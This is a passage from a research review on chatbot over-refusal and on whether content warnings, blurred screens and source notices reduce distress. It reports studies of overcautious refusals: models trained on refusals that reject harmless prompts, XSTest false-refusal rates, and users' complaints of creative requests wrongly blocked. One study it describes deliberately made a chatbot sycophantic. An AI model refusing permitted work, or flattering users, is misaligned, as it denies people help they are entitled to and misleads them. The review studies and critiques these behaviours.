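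Even for dangerous information, a higher refusal rate doesn't mean better protection. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 protein-design prompts in sets of three. The prompts in each set described the same kind of task but had different target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risky prompts from the harmless ones, with a score of 0.787 on J, a measure of this ability, but it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at catching the riskiest requests.

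### Why refusing one topic spreads to others

A designer may want to restrict only part of a subject. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. They wanted it to keep answering factual questions about the same elections. They had the model write its own refusals to about 40,000 manipulative prompts, retrying with stronger instructions whenever it complied with a prompt, and then trained it on those refusals.

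The training raised refusals of the manipulative prompts it targeted from 9.5% to 84.8%. Although it included refusals only of political requests, it also changed how the model responded to other prompts. On three general collections of harmful prompts, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. On XSTest, false refusals rose from 2% to 74% of the 250 safe prompts, which only sound dangerous.

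A model trained only on refusals sees no examples of when to answer, so it can fit its training data by refusing almost every request. BlenderBot's safety training went wrong in a similar way, and the chatbot changed the subject in nearly every Reddit thread.

The wording of refusals may make models refuse more harmless prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) distinguish two signals in a prompt, its meaning and its surface wording. In the training data, a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that" follows every harmful prompt, whatever its topic. They argue that the model therefore learns to link the sentence to alarming words, which harmless prompts can also contain.

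Different refusals may also depend on the same mechanism inside the model. Jordan cites research which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. If so, training that strengthens this direction for political requests would also make the model more likely to refuse balloon questions. López-Ávila and colleagues didn't test which explanation was right.

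The spread isn't inevitable in a model this size. ThinkSafe, an earlier method that López-Ávila and colleagues adapted, used the same model but trained it on many kinds of harmful prompt. In the published results, the model had an average unsafe-response rate of 5.6% and a false-refusal rate of only 1.2% on XSTest. It was much less safe than the model with the 0.14% unsafe-response rate, but far more useful. The tests may have differed in their details.

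### Adding examples near the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues tried to narrow the refusals by training the model on examples of what it should still answer. They wrote harmless counterparts to manipulative prompts, keeping the topic and changing only the user's aim. They added about 5,000 of these counterparts to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. The model that scored 0.74 on XSTest came from a separate training run, so these results don't show how much the counterparts would have helped it.

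| | Without harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts wrongly refused | 0.3294 | 0.0416 |
| Harmful prompts correctly refused | 0.9188 | 0.8772 |
| Youden's J | 0.59 | 0.84 |

After the change, the model answered 443 more harmless prompts and complied with 64 more harmful ones. If harmless and harmful requests are equally common, the change is worthwhile unless complying with a harmful request is more than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The change looks better when most requests are harmless, as they are for most chatbots.

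The source of the example answers also mattered. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added ordinary harmless prompts. When they replaced another model's replies with Qwen's own, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly.

These experiments covered one topic and mostly one small model. Political manipulation also differs from offensive text and dangerous technical information because it mainly harms the voters it misleads. But the method should suit offensive requests, since acceptable and harmful ones often have identical wording and differ only in purpose. A designer could pair a request for a prison guard's taunts in a novel with a request for taunts to send to a colleague, and train the model to answer the first and refuse the second.

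### Rewarding the safest useful answer

Boundary examples still leave the model to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI trained its earlier models to make that choice based on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the request that was worded like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one outright.

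Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the restricted detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. It then writes replies to many prompts, and other models score each reply to produce a reward:

r = h × s

Here s measures safety, from 0 for a severe breach of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor breaches in between. Helpfulness, h, also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can score high on h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering relevant alternatives.

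Because the scores are multiplied, a reply must score well on both to be rated highly. Suppose a company's policy bans slurs and the novelist asks for taunts that include them. The following scores are invented.

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene as requested | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| The scene with one mild slur | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
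| A menacing scene without slurs | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

A bare refusal receives little reward during training, which encourages the model to give whatever help the policy allows. OpenAI also loosened its policy on wrongdoing so that the model can, for example, describe common car-theft tactics in general terms, but not give details that would make a theft materially easier. The model should still refuse anyone who states an intention to cause harm.

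Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. Three to five people who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared each pair of replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
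|---|---|---|
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |

Gains in safety were larger on a broader set of about 9,000 prompts, with replies scored by automated graders. GPT-5's safety score was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5's unsafe replies were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

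The smaller pair is better evidence for the method, and most of its gain was in helpfulness. Some of that gain comes from the automated 1-to-4 scale, on which every bare refusal scores 1. On malicious requests, the new training raised the score by more than a point, which a model could achieve largely by adding safety advice to its refusals. The human reviewers' preferences don't depend on this scale, and they match the results of Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which users preferred partial compliance to refusals.

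Most of this evidence concerns help with dangerous or illegal activities. The 9,000 prompts included hate speech and erotica, and GPT-5 broke the policy less often than o3 on these too, but nobody measured distress. The method also suits offensive text less well. An overview of how thieves steal cars is less dangerous than instructions and may still satisfy a curious reader. But a novelist who needs an insult for a scene can't use a general description of one.

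Safe completions can be more candid than the vague answers Zheng and colleagues tested. GPT-5 began its reply about fireworks by stating which details it wouldn't provide, and the reward counts a transparent refusal as helpful. But the reward doesn't clearly penalise a reply that omits something without saying so, so a model might still write a menacing scene without slurs and not mention that it left them out.

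### Teaching reasons and adding alternatives

Safe-completion training requires a detailed policy and models to grade every reply. Kim and Kim tried a method that needs far fewer resources. They took 256 refusals from an existing safety dataset and split each into a stock refusal sentence and the reason that followed it. They then trained copies of several small models on different parts, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

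With both the stock refusal sentence and the reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 71% with only the reasons, and 80% with reasons that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money. Moving the refusal sentence from the start of the response to the end raised the figure from 39% to 60%. These results support the idea that the stock sentence causes much of the over-refusal.

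Training on reasons alone made the model slightly less safe. Its compliance stayed at 2% on one collection of harmful prompts but rose from 2% to 6% on another. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, another small model, which answered 75% of the safe prompts instead of 49% but also complied with a few more harmful ones. Llama's 71% is still far below the rates of current commercial models, so the experiment is more useful for explaining over-refusal than for building a finished chatbot.

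Users may not like the refusals that remain. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on reasons replied that this was "highly illegal and dangerous" without saying that it was declining. This resembles the accusing style that Li and colleagues found in most refusals. A designer could avoid this style by training on reasons that cite the system's rules, though Kim and Kim didn't test whether that would reduce false refusals as much.

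Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, left the model's training alone and adjusted its internal activity as it wrote. They found one direction that separates harmful prompts the model refuses from those it answers, and another that separates explained refusals from curt ones. If a new prompt's activity points on average towards refusal, the system adds both directions, with strengths that change at each step i of a reply of maximum length T:

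refusal strength = initial strength × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = initial strength × (1 + √(i/T))

A quarter of the way through the reply, the push towards refusing has halved and the push towards explanations and alternatives has grown by half, so the model declines first and then offers something useful. Kwon and colleagues report that responses to harmful requests became more constructive, especially in models that otherwise gave short refusals, and that performance on harmless requests did not drop.

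ALTSTEER can improve a refusal but probably can't prevent a mistaken one. It intervenes when the model is already likely to refuse, so if the model were about to wrongly refuse the balloon question, ALTSTEER would also push it towards refusing. Kim and Kim's training addresses that mistake, while safe completions make the reply more useful even when the model misjudges the request.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, introduced reasons much earlier. They inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the documents from which models of up to 3 billion parameters first learned language. These models were better than ordinary ones at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and they generally avoided refusing harmless requests. The approach is much harder to adopt because it requires training a model from scratch.

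### What users say is wrongly blocked

Benchmarks contain harmless requests that researchers thought of, while *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws them from users' complaints. The University of Chicago researchers searched Reddit forums for posts about moderation in six generative tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and the image generator Midjourney. They found 1,123 relevant posts about creative work and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments.

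Users of five of the six tools described blocks on harmless requests. Some complaints resemble the lexical overfitting described in XSTest. One person who asked ChatGPT's image generator for a portrait reported that the word "headshot" was banned, presumably because it can also mean a shot to the head. Others said that requests for pictures of children could trigger filters for child abuse. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the study, fiction writers also encountered blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories.

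Users of five tools also complained of inconsistency. One user found that a tool refused to make an image of Batman marrying Catwoman but allowed one of Nightwing marrying Starfire, two other comic-book heroes. These complaints seem to conflict with Jordan's finding that most refusals persist when someone repeats a request. But most of the users' examples came from image tools in 2024 or earlier. Some of those tools may have checked each picture after generating it, so the same harmless request could pass once and fail the next time.

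False refusals can also discourage users from sending requests at all. One person described thinking of something to try, "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings", and giving up on the tool. No benchmark counts these unsent requests, so measured over-refusal rates understate b for cautious users. The threat of losing an account probably adds to the fear. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 tools and found that five linked account restrictions to generating forbidden content.

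The same policies offered users little help with mistaken restrictions. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for suspended accounts rather than blocked requests or replies. DreamStudio, an image tool that blurs pictures it classifies as offensive, advised dissatisfied users to try a different prompt.

Gao and colleagues can't say how common false refusals were, because they searched for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", which people use mostly when something has gone wrong, and relied on users' own accounts of what was harmless. Users of three tools also praised the filters, and one was glad that ChatGPT's image generator blocked fake pornography of real people. That filter protects the person in the picture, so the user's wish to see it matters little.

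Most of the creative complaints concern material that would affect only the person who asked for it. For this material, Gao and colleagues recommend warnings instead of blocks where possible.

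## Whether warnings and blurred screens reduce distress

Replacing a block with a content warning, as Gao and colleagues recommend, lets users see material that a filter would have withheld. It also exposes them to the distress that the material causes, unless the warning reduces it. A warning could lead some users to turn away, which would lower v, the chance of reading the text, and help others prepare before reading on, which would lower d, the distress it causes. But the warning can also cause anticipatory anxiety, or unease before the content appears, which adds to w. Psychologists have measured all of these effects, though with photographs, films and set passages instead of chatbot replies.

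### What twelve studies found

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023), Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of all the experiments they could find on content warnings, which researchers often call trigger warnings. Twelve of 236 articles qualified, according to The Mental Elf's blog review, *Trigger warnings*. The warnings had to tell people that the material might stir up memories or emotions linked to past experiences, which excluded general notices such as film age ratings.

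The results use Cohen's d, a standard measure that is unrelated to the d in the formula for expected harm:

Cohen's d = (average with a warning − average without one) / standard deviation

Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine studies that used different questionnaires. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores for negative feeling had a standard deviation of 5 points, a d of 0.43 would be a difference of about 2 points, and a d of 0.02 would be a tenth of a point.

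The effects in the table come from a summary by Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention website. The number of studies for each effect comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

| Outcome | Studies | Cohen's d | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety after the warning, before the content | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after the content | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
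| Avoiding the content | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the content | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The result for distress after seeing the content is the most informative because its confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, includes a reduction of at most 0.05 standard deviations, which few people would notice. The increase in anticipatory anxiety could be anywhere from trivial to large. At the central estimate, about 67% of warned people would be more anxious than the average unwarned person, compared with 50% if warnings made no difference.

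Eleven of the 12 studies concluded that warnings were ineffective. Findings on avoidance were mixed, and in some circumstances a warning made people more likely to engage with negative material.

Warnings are meant mainly for trauma survivors, and only two of the combined effects came from samples that excluded them, so their exclusion is not a good explanation for the lack of a measured benefit. But the participants were mostly Western adults, and most studies measured their reactions in a single session, so they could have missed small effects that build up in someone who sees warnings every day.

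In the earlier invented example, a warning that neither turned readers away nor made the text less upsetting would raise expected harm from 0.18 to 0.21 points per reply, because it would still make readers anxious beforehand.

### Whether people turn away

Instagram covers some upsetting pictures with a sensitive-content screen, which blurs the picture and shows a warning until the user removes it. In two studies of these screens reported in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2022) asked people whether they would want to uncover a picture or gave them the chance to do it. Between 80% and 85% wanted to or did. They found no evidence that people with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were more likely to leave the picture covered.

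In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) tested whether people would uncover one blurred picture out of curiosity and then leave the rest alone. They placed a series of blurred pictures among pleasant and neutral ones. Most participants uncovered the first blurred picture, and many went on to uncover others. Vulnerable people again behaved much like everyone else.

Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister (2023), in *A nervous wait*, describe 263 Americans in the same project who browsed a mock Instagram feed for five minutes. On average, they uncovered 71% of the screened pictures. About half uncovered all of them, and 5% uncovered none.

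These researchers correctly conclude that screens fail to deter most people, but a designer also has to count the pictures that people left covered. If a screen cut reading by 29%, the total in the invented example would fall from 0.18 to about 0.16, even with the anticipatory anxiety included. The real reduction may be smaller, because people might have skipped some of the pictures anyway, and the mock feed had no unscreened upsetting pictures for comparison.

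Leaving pictures covered also seemed to spare people little distress. Anxiety rose about as much among participants who left some pictures covered as among those who uncovered them all. The share of pictures a person uncovered accounted for about 2% of the variation in how much their anxiety rose. One or two upsetting pictures may have caused most of the increase. The people who kept uncovering pictures may also have been those who minded them least, in which case the comparison understates how much distress the others avoided.

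Laboratory studies may exaggerate how often people look, because participants tend to do what they think the researchers want. The *Nervous wait* team excluded 34 people who said they uncovered pictures because they thought the task required it. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution*, that taking part in a laboratory study is "inherently coercive".

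A 2025 study avoided this problem by following people through their ordinary use of social media. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning*, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for seven days, recording when they saw a warning and whether they then viewed the content. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content, mostly out of curiosity. People with a history of trauma, or with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression, were no more likely to avoid the content. The study had no comparison group without warnings. It may also have missed some successful avoidance, since people who carefully choose whom to follow will see fewer warnings.

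These findings weaken one of the main arguments for warnings over filters, that a warning could protect unusually sensitive users without restricting anyone else. This only works if those users recognise the risk and turn away, and on Instagram they seem no more inclined to do so than other people.

### Whether a warning prepares people

Warnings could still help people who go on to view the content, if they use the time to compose themselves. *A nervous wait* reports two experiments that tested this without letting participants choose whether to view it. In the first, 203 people viewed 60 images in a mock feed for five seconds each. For about half of them, 20 of the images were blurred screens with a warning, while the rest saw plain grey covers in those positions. Neither group saw what was underneath.

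Anxiety rose from start to end among people who saw the warnings (Cohen's d = 0.39) and hardly changed among those who saw grey covers (d = 0.02). The difference persisted among participants who believed that the covers hid something unpleasant, so unsuspecting participants probably don't explain all of it. Among those who held this belief, anxiety rose by 1.3 points with the warnings, on a scale from 6 to 24, and not at all with the grey covers. That is a modest increase after 20 warnings in five minutes, and a chatbot user would rarely see so many.

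In the other experiment, all 220 people saw the upsetting pictures, and half saw a five-second warning screen before each one. Anxiety rose sharply and by similar amounts in both groups. The data favoured no difference between the groups by about six to one for anxiety, but only by about two to one for negative feelings in general. The warnings therefore did not make the pictures less upsetting. Their own effect did not noticeably add to the total distress either, perhaps because the pictures' effect was so much larger.

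Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, offer a plausible reason for this. Warnings usually tell people that they may become distressed but "do not explain how to reduce these reactions", so they do little to prepare people.

### Better warnings

Many warnings also don't tell people what is coming. Some posts carry only the letters "TW". Simister (2024), in *Beyond the blur*, asked participants why they had uncovered pictures, and the reason they endorsed most strongly was wanting to know what the picture was. Simister then varied how much the screens revealed, and participants uncovered pictures least often when the screen described what was underneath.

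A description would not help if reading it were as distressing as seeing the picture. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) reports two experiments on this risk. Screens with brief descriptions raised anxiety no more than ordinary screens did, but detailed descriptions raised it more. In the second experiment, people saw one screen, with or without a brief description, and could choose to uncover the picture. Most people in both groups did, and they found the picture about equally distressing. A brief description therefore seems worth adding, because it deters some people from looking and apparently causes the rest no extra distress.

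Vague warnings may also have delayed effects. In an experiment reported in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026), 143 adults watched a 12-minute film with scenes of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group read a detailed warning about the violence and possible reactions such as anxiety or unwanted memories. Another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw only an age restriction. Anxiety was similar in all three groups, but over the next three days the group with the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than the group with the detailed one.

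*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) concludes that warnings are most beneficial when they specify the content and the likely reactions. That overstates the benefit, because neither the group given a detailed warning nor the group that saw only an age restriction had the extra memories that followed the vague warning. The experiment therefore suggests that a vague warning can be worse than none, not that a detailed one helps. With about 48 people in each group, even that finding needs to be replicated. The detailed warning didn't raise anxiety, but the detailed descriptions of pictures did, so it is unclear how much detail is too much.

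A bigger change is to tell people how to manage their feelings. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress*, published in December 2025, reports two studies of this approach. In the first, the researchers taught participants distraction (turning attention elsewhere) and reappraisal (reinterpreting what they saw so that it upset them less). The participants then viewed upsetting pictures, each after a screen that told them to use one of the techniques or gave no instruction. They reported less distress after either kind of instruction than after none.

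Because the same people saw every version, they could have guessed what the researchers hoped for and adjusted their ratings. The second study partly addresses this problem because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive distraction instructions or none, and those who received them again reported less distress. Even so, people who have just followed an instruction to feel better may be inclined to say it worked.

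*No evidence of protection* reports that imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass did not reduce psychological harm in content moderation, the work of reviewing posts that may break a platform's rules. Distraction would not suit a chatbot well, because people can't follow a text while thinking about something else. Reappraisal is more promising. Before the prison scene, a chatbot could remind the novelist that the guard is an invented character whose taunts are aimed at another invented character. The novelist already knows this, and nobody seems to have tested whether such a reminder would help a less prepared reader.

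### Choice and respect

Some defenders of warnings think distress is the wrong test, because a warning lets people decide what to see, and offering one is considerate whether or not it changes their mood. The Mental Elf gives the example of some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians, for whom seeing the name or picture of someone who has died can break a strongly held cultural prohibition. A warning lets them avoid this, and a questionnaire about anxiety would not measure most of the warning's value.

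The argument from choice fits Feinberg's view that voluntary exposure makes an offence less serious. Someone who reads a clear description of a picture and uncovers it anyway has less reason to complain than someone who comes across it while scrolling, even if both feel equally sick. But the choice has to be informed. "This photo contains sensitive content" gives people little information to decide with, so the argument supports brief descriptions much more than the warnings most platforms use.

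People seem to like warnings. For *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 American social media users, who were generally positive about warnings but had a limited understanding of how people use them. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024) found that students in Germany also favoured warnings, though their beliefs about the effects did not match the evidence. About 42% thought warnings reduce negative reactions.

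Some of the demand for warnings may therefore come from the mistaken belief that they reduce distress, but people can want warnings without believing this. Bridgland still uses them in class, but tells students that the warnings won't change how the material makes them feel.

The claim about respect is easier to test than the claim about choice, but the evidence supports it less. Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Sending Signals*, showed 738 American undergraduates short videos of an instructor lecturing on trauma. The instructor began with a trigger warning, a statement that the classroom was a safe space, both, or neither. The warnings had no overall effect on how students saw the instructor or the class. The safe-space statement made the instructor seem more caring and trustworthy, and it made students feel safer and more willing to discuss controversial topics. It also made the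 instructor seem more left-wing and more supportive of censorship.

The safe-space notice, unlike the trigger warning, told students to "feel free to disengage as necessary". Permission to leave may matter more to people than a prediction that they will be upset. But Pratt and colleagues did not test this permission separately from the phrase "safe space", which could equally have made the difference.

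In the violent-film experiment, participants in all three groups reported feeling highly respected and free to choose. Setionago takes this as a sign that people appreciate warnings, but one group saw only an age restriction, so these feelings can't be attributed to the warnings.

Warnings can also shift responsibility onto the person who receives them. Participants in workshops on medical teaching, described in *Applying Trauma‐Informed Principles to Support Learner Engagement and Wellbeing* (2026), raised this concern even though they thought warnings build trust. The Mental Elf's reviewers worry that warnings could become a box-ticking exercise, and argue that how people present distressing information matters more than whether they add a warning. This argument applies especially to chatbots, because their designers can change the text itself.

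### Warnings before chatbot replies

No published experiment appears to have put content warnings on offensive chatbot replies and measured distress. Pasch's data on disclaimers show only which replies users preferred. More generally, *AI Watchdog* (2026) observes that researchers who design protective interfaces have rarely checked whether the interfaces change users' later decisions in generated dialogue.

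The closest experiment is about flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. A third banner, which only labelled the chatbot as AI, had no detectable effect.

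The two stronger banners slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot (Cohen's d between −0.11 and −0.18). They also made the chatbot seem less objective and participants less likely to want to use it again. But they didn't reliably make participants less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to make amends. They also didn't reduce the feeling of being understood and cared for. A small benefit is still possible, since the confidence interval for willingness to make amends reached 0.17 with one banner, just above the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

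Warnings about flattery, like warnings about distressing pictures, changed what people expected without much changing how the content affected them. A warning might work better against insults, because people presumably want to resist them, whereas someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to resist it.

Warnings have been more useful against factual mistakes than against distress. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning lowered participants' accuracy ratings for machine-written passages that contained errors, but not for true passages. Readers who expect errors can look for them and discount them, but there is nothing similar they can do when they expect an insult.

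Warnings are also less useful for chatbot replies than for pictures. People take in a picture at a glance, before they can decide not to, but text takes longer to read, so they can stop after the first unpleasant line. Paradise Vit and Puzis observe in *The use of trigger warnings on social media* that platforms that automatically put warnings on some images and videos do so less often for text, and this difference may be one reason why.

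When the user hasn't asked for offensive text, a warning is usually the wrong tool. If a system can detect that a help bot's next message is insulting, it can replace the message. Warning users that an answer about refunds may insult them would be absurd, and they would probably read it anyway.

The system will also put warnings on many harmless replies. With p and D again as the probability that a reply is offensive and the distress from reading an offensive one, let u be the unease a warning causes and q the share of readers it turns away. If warnings do nothing for the people who read on, a warning reduces distress only when

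p > u / (q × D)

Suppose u is 1 point and D is 10. If 15% of readers turn away, as in the single-picture studies, a warning is justified only if the reply has at least a 67% chance of being offensive. If 29% turn away, the threshold falls to 34%. In the earlier base-rate example, only about 8% of flagged replies were offensive, so putting warnings on all of them would cause more distress than it prevented. A false warning still harms the user less than a false block, because the reply remains available. The rule also leaves out any value in having the choice, which might justify warning somewhat more often.

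A warning tells users little when they have asked for offensive text. A novelist who requests a guard's taunts already expects them, so a warning is unlikely to make the novelist curious or prevent a surprise. Repeating it before each new draft would be a nuisance and might make the occasional reader uneasy.

Warnings make the most sense when the user has chosen a subject without realising how disturbing the answer could be. A student who asks how a prison treated its inmates may expect dates and numbers and get a description of torture. A chatbot can first write a short, restrained account, say that it has left out the details of the torture, and offer to add them. Instagram users don't have this option, because they can only satisfy their curiosity about a blurred picture by looking at it.

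This would turn the warning into a brief description useful in itself. The experiments with screens give some reason to expect that fewer people would go on to the graphic version, since people uncovered fewer pictures when they knew what the pictures showed. The chatbot would also tell the user what it had left out, unlike the vague answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The student who needs the details would have to send a second message, which is a minor inconvenience for one question but would irritate a historian who asks fifty.

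## Whether explaining the source or apologising reduces offence

Besides warning users about what a text contains, designers can tell them that a machine wrote it, explain how it came about, or apologise for it. These framings assume that offence depends partly on the motive a listener sees behind the words. "You'll never finish that novel" hurts more from a rival than from a friend who is teasing. If people think a chatbot can't feel contempt, reminding them that a chatbot wrote an insult might make it hurt less.

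### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

The best evidence that explaining the source reduces offence concerns hiring, not chatbots. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies with 3,978 participants. In the main test, 770 Americans read that a technology company hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave women lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and half that a self-learning algorithm did. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how angry, outraged and disgusted the discrimination made them.

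Average outrage was 73.4 toward the specialist and 61.1 toward the algorithm (Cohen's d = 0.42). Participants also judged the algorithm to be less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The first 240 participants had shown no clear difference, so the researchers recruited more, which makes a false positive more likely. But in all five further experiments, on race, age and gender discrimination, participants were less outraged at the algorithm.

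Another study changed the apparent motive directly. Some participants read that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, while others read that the company was founded by women and paid both sexes equally. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 for the first algorithm and 4.96 for the second, compared with 5.85 for a biased person. People evidently take an algorithm's makers into account, so a user who already thinks a chatbot's developer is bigoted or careless may be as offended by its output as by a person's. However, the participants may also just have disliked everything about the sexist company.

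These studies measured outrage among onlookers, not distress among the people the algorithm rejected, and Bigman and colleagues say they don't know whether those people would react the same way. In their largest replication, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women was smaller and could have been due to chance. Motive may also matter less for insults than for hiring. People have to guess whether a low rating reflects prejudice or a real difference in qualifications before they know what to feel, but a reply that calls the user worthless is demeaning whatever produced it.

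Less outrage also has a drawback. In the last study, 225 men judged whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Their average rating was 67 out of 100 when a person had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the legal test they applied requires intent. Still, a company that taught users to blame the machine might face less pressure to fix it.

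The company may still be blamed, though. Participants were about as outraged at the company after discrimination by an algorithm (64.5) as after discrimination by a person (60.2). They had already been angrier at the company for letting an algorithm screen people at all. People also don't always judge machines more leniently. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated an AI as less moral than a person facing the same dilemma (53 points versus 62), though they didn't think its choice was more wrong.

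### Rudeness from a person or a chatbot

Only one small experiment appears to have compared rudeness from a chatbot with rudeness from a person. In the bachelor's thesis *Does it matter who is rude?*, Ludlage (2026) had 104 people chat online for about four minutes on everyday subjects. They all talked to an OpenAI model, but Ludlage told some of them that their partner was another participant. The model was either friendly, or dismissive and argumentative, and its instructions ruled out slurs and threats. Afterwards, participants rated six unpleasant feelings from the PANAS questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

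| | Polite partner | Rude partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings, told it was a chatbot | 1.75 | 2.65 | 0.90 |
| Negative feelings, told it was a person | 1.79 | 3.20 | 1.41 |
| Anger, told it was a chatbot | 1.49 | 2.64 | 1.15 |
| Anger, told it was a person | 1.58 | 3.65 | 2.07 |

Rudeness seemed to upset people less when they knew it came from a chatbot, but the difference in overall negative feelings could easily be due to chance. The result for anger is stronger, but Ludlage tested twelve emotions, and a test of all twelve together showed no reliable effect. The conditions also differed in other ways, since the supposed person typed more slowly and followed different instructions, and some participants suspected that this person was an AI.

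Participants' comments fit the idea about motive. Several people found the rude chatbot funny or sassy, while those who thought they were talking to a rude person more often felt attacked. But rudeness also clearly upset people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, raising their negative feelings about two thirds as much as it did for people who thought their partner was human.

An older experiment with a robot had a similar result. Tay, Low and colleagues (2016), in *Types of humor that robots can play*, showed 58 students jokes performed by a human actor or by a robot that copied the performance. The students felt less disgust at racist and sexist jokes when the robot told them. The jokes disparaged groups rather than the person watching, so the experiment is closer to a chatbot repeating a bigoted joke than to one insulting its user.

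Even if the source matters, a notice can only help people who don't already know it. If, for example, one user in twenty wrongly believed a person was typing, and Ludlage's averages for negative feelings were exactly right, correcting all of these users would lower the average distress from rudeness by less than 3%. Most chatbot users have already made whatever allowance they will make for a machine. A reminder could do more if people forget during a conversation that they are talking to a machine, but Ludlage didn't test that.

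People seem to discount good behaviour from a machine as well as bad. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, companies got less credit for gender equality when an algorithm had favoured women than when a person had. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* describes experiments in which more than 6,000 people received supportive messages written by AI. The messages produced more positive feelings, and seemed more empathetic, when people believed a human had written them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human.

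Knowing that they are talking to a machine can also reassure people. Across six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people worried less about being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a person, and that this improved their well-being. A reminder of the source could therefore make a companion chatbot's support feel less warm but also less risky to accept, though neither effect matters much for a shop's customer service chatbot.

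### Notices in chatbot products

Some products put this kind of information in a standing notice. Meta asked people who tried BlenderBot 3, a later version of the chatbot Xu and colleagues tested, to acknowledge that it might offend them. Some companion apps label their characters as invented. ChatGPT displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

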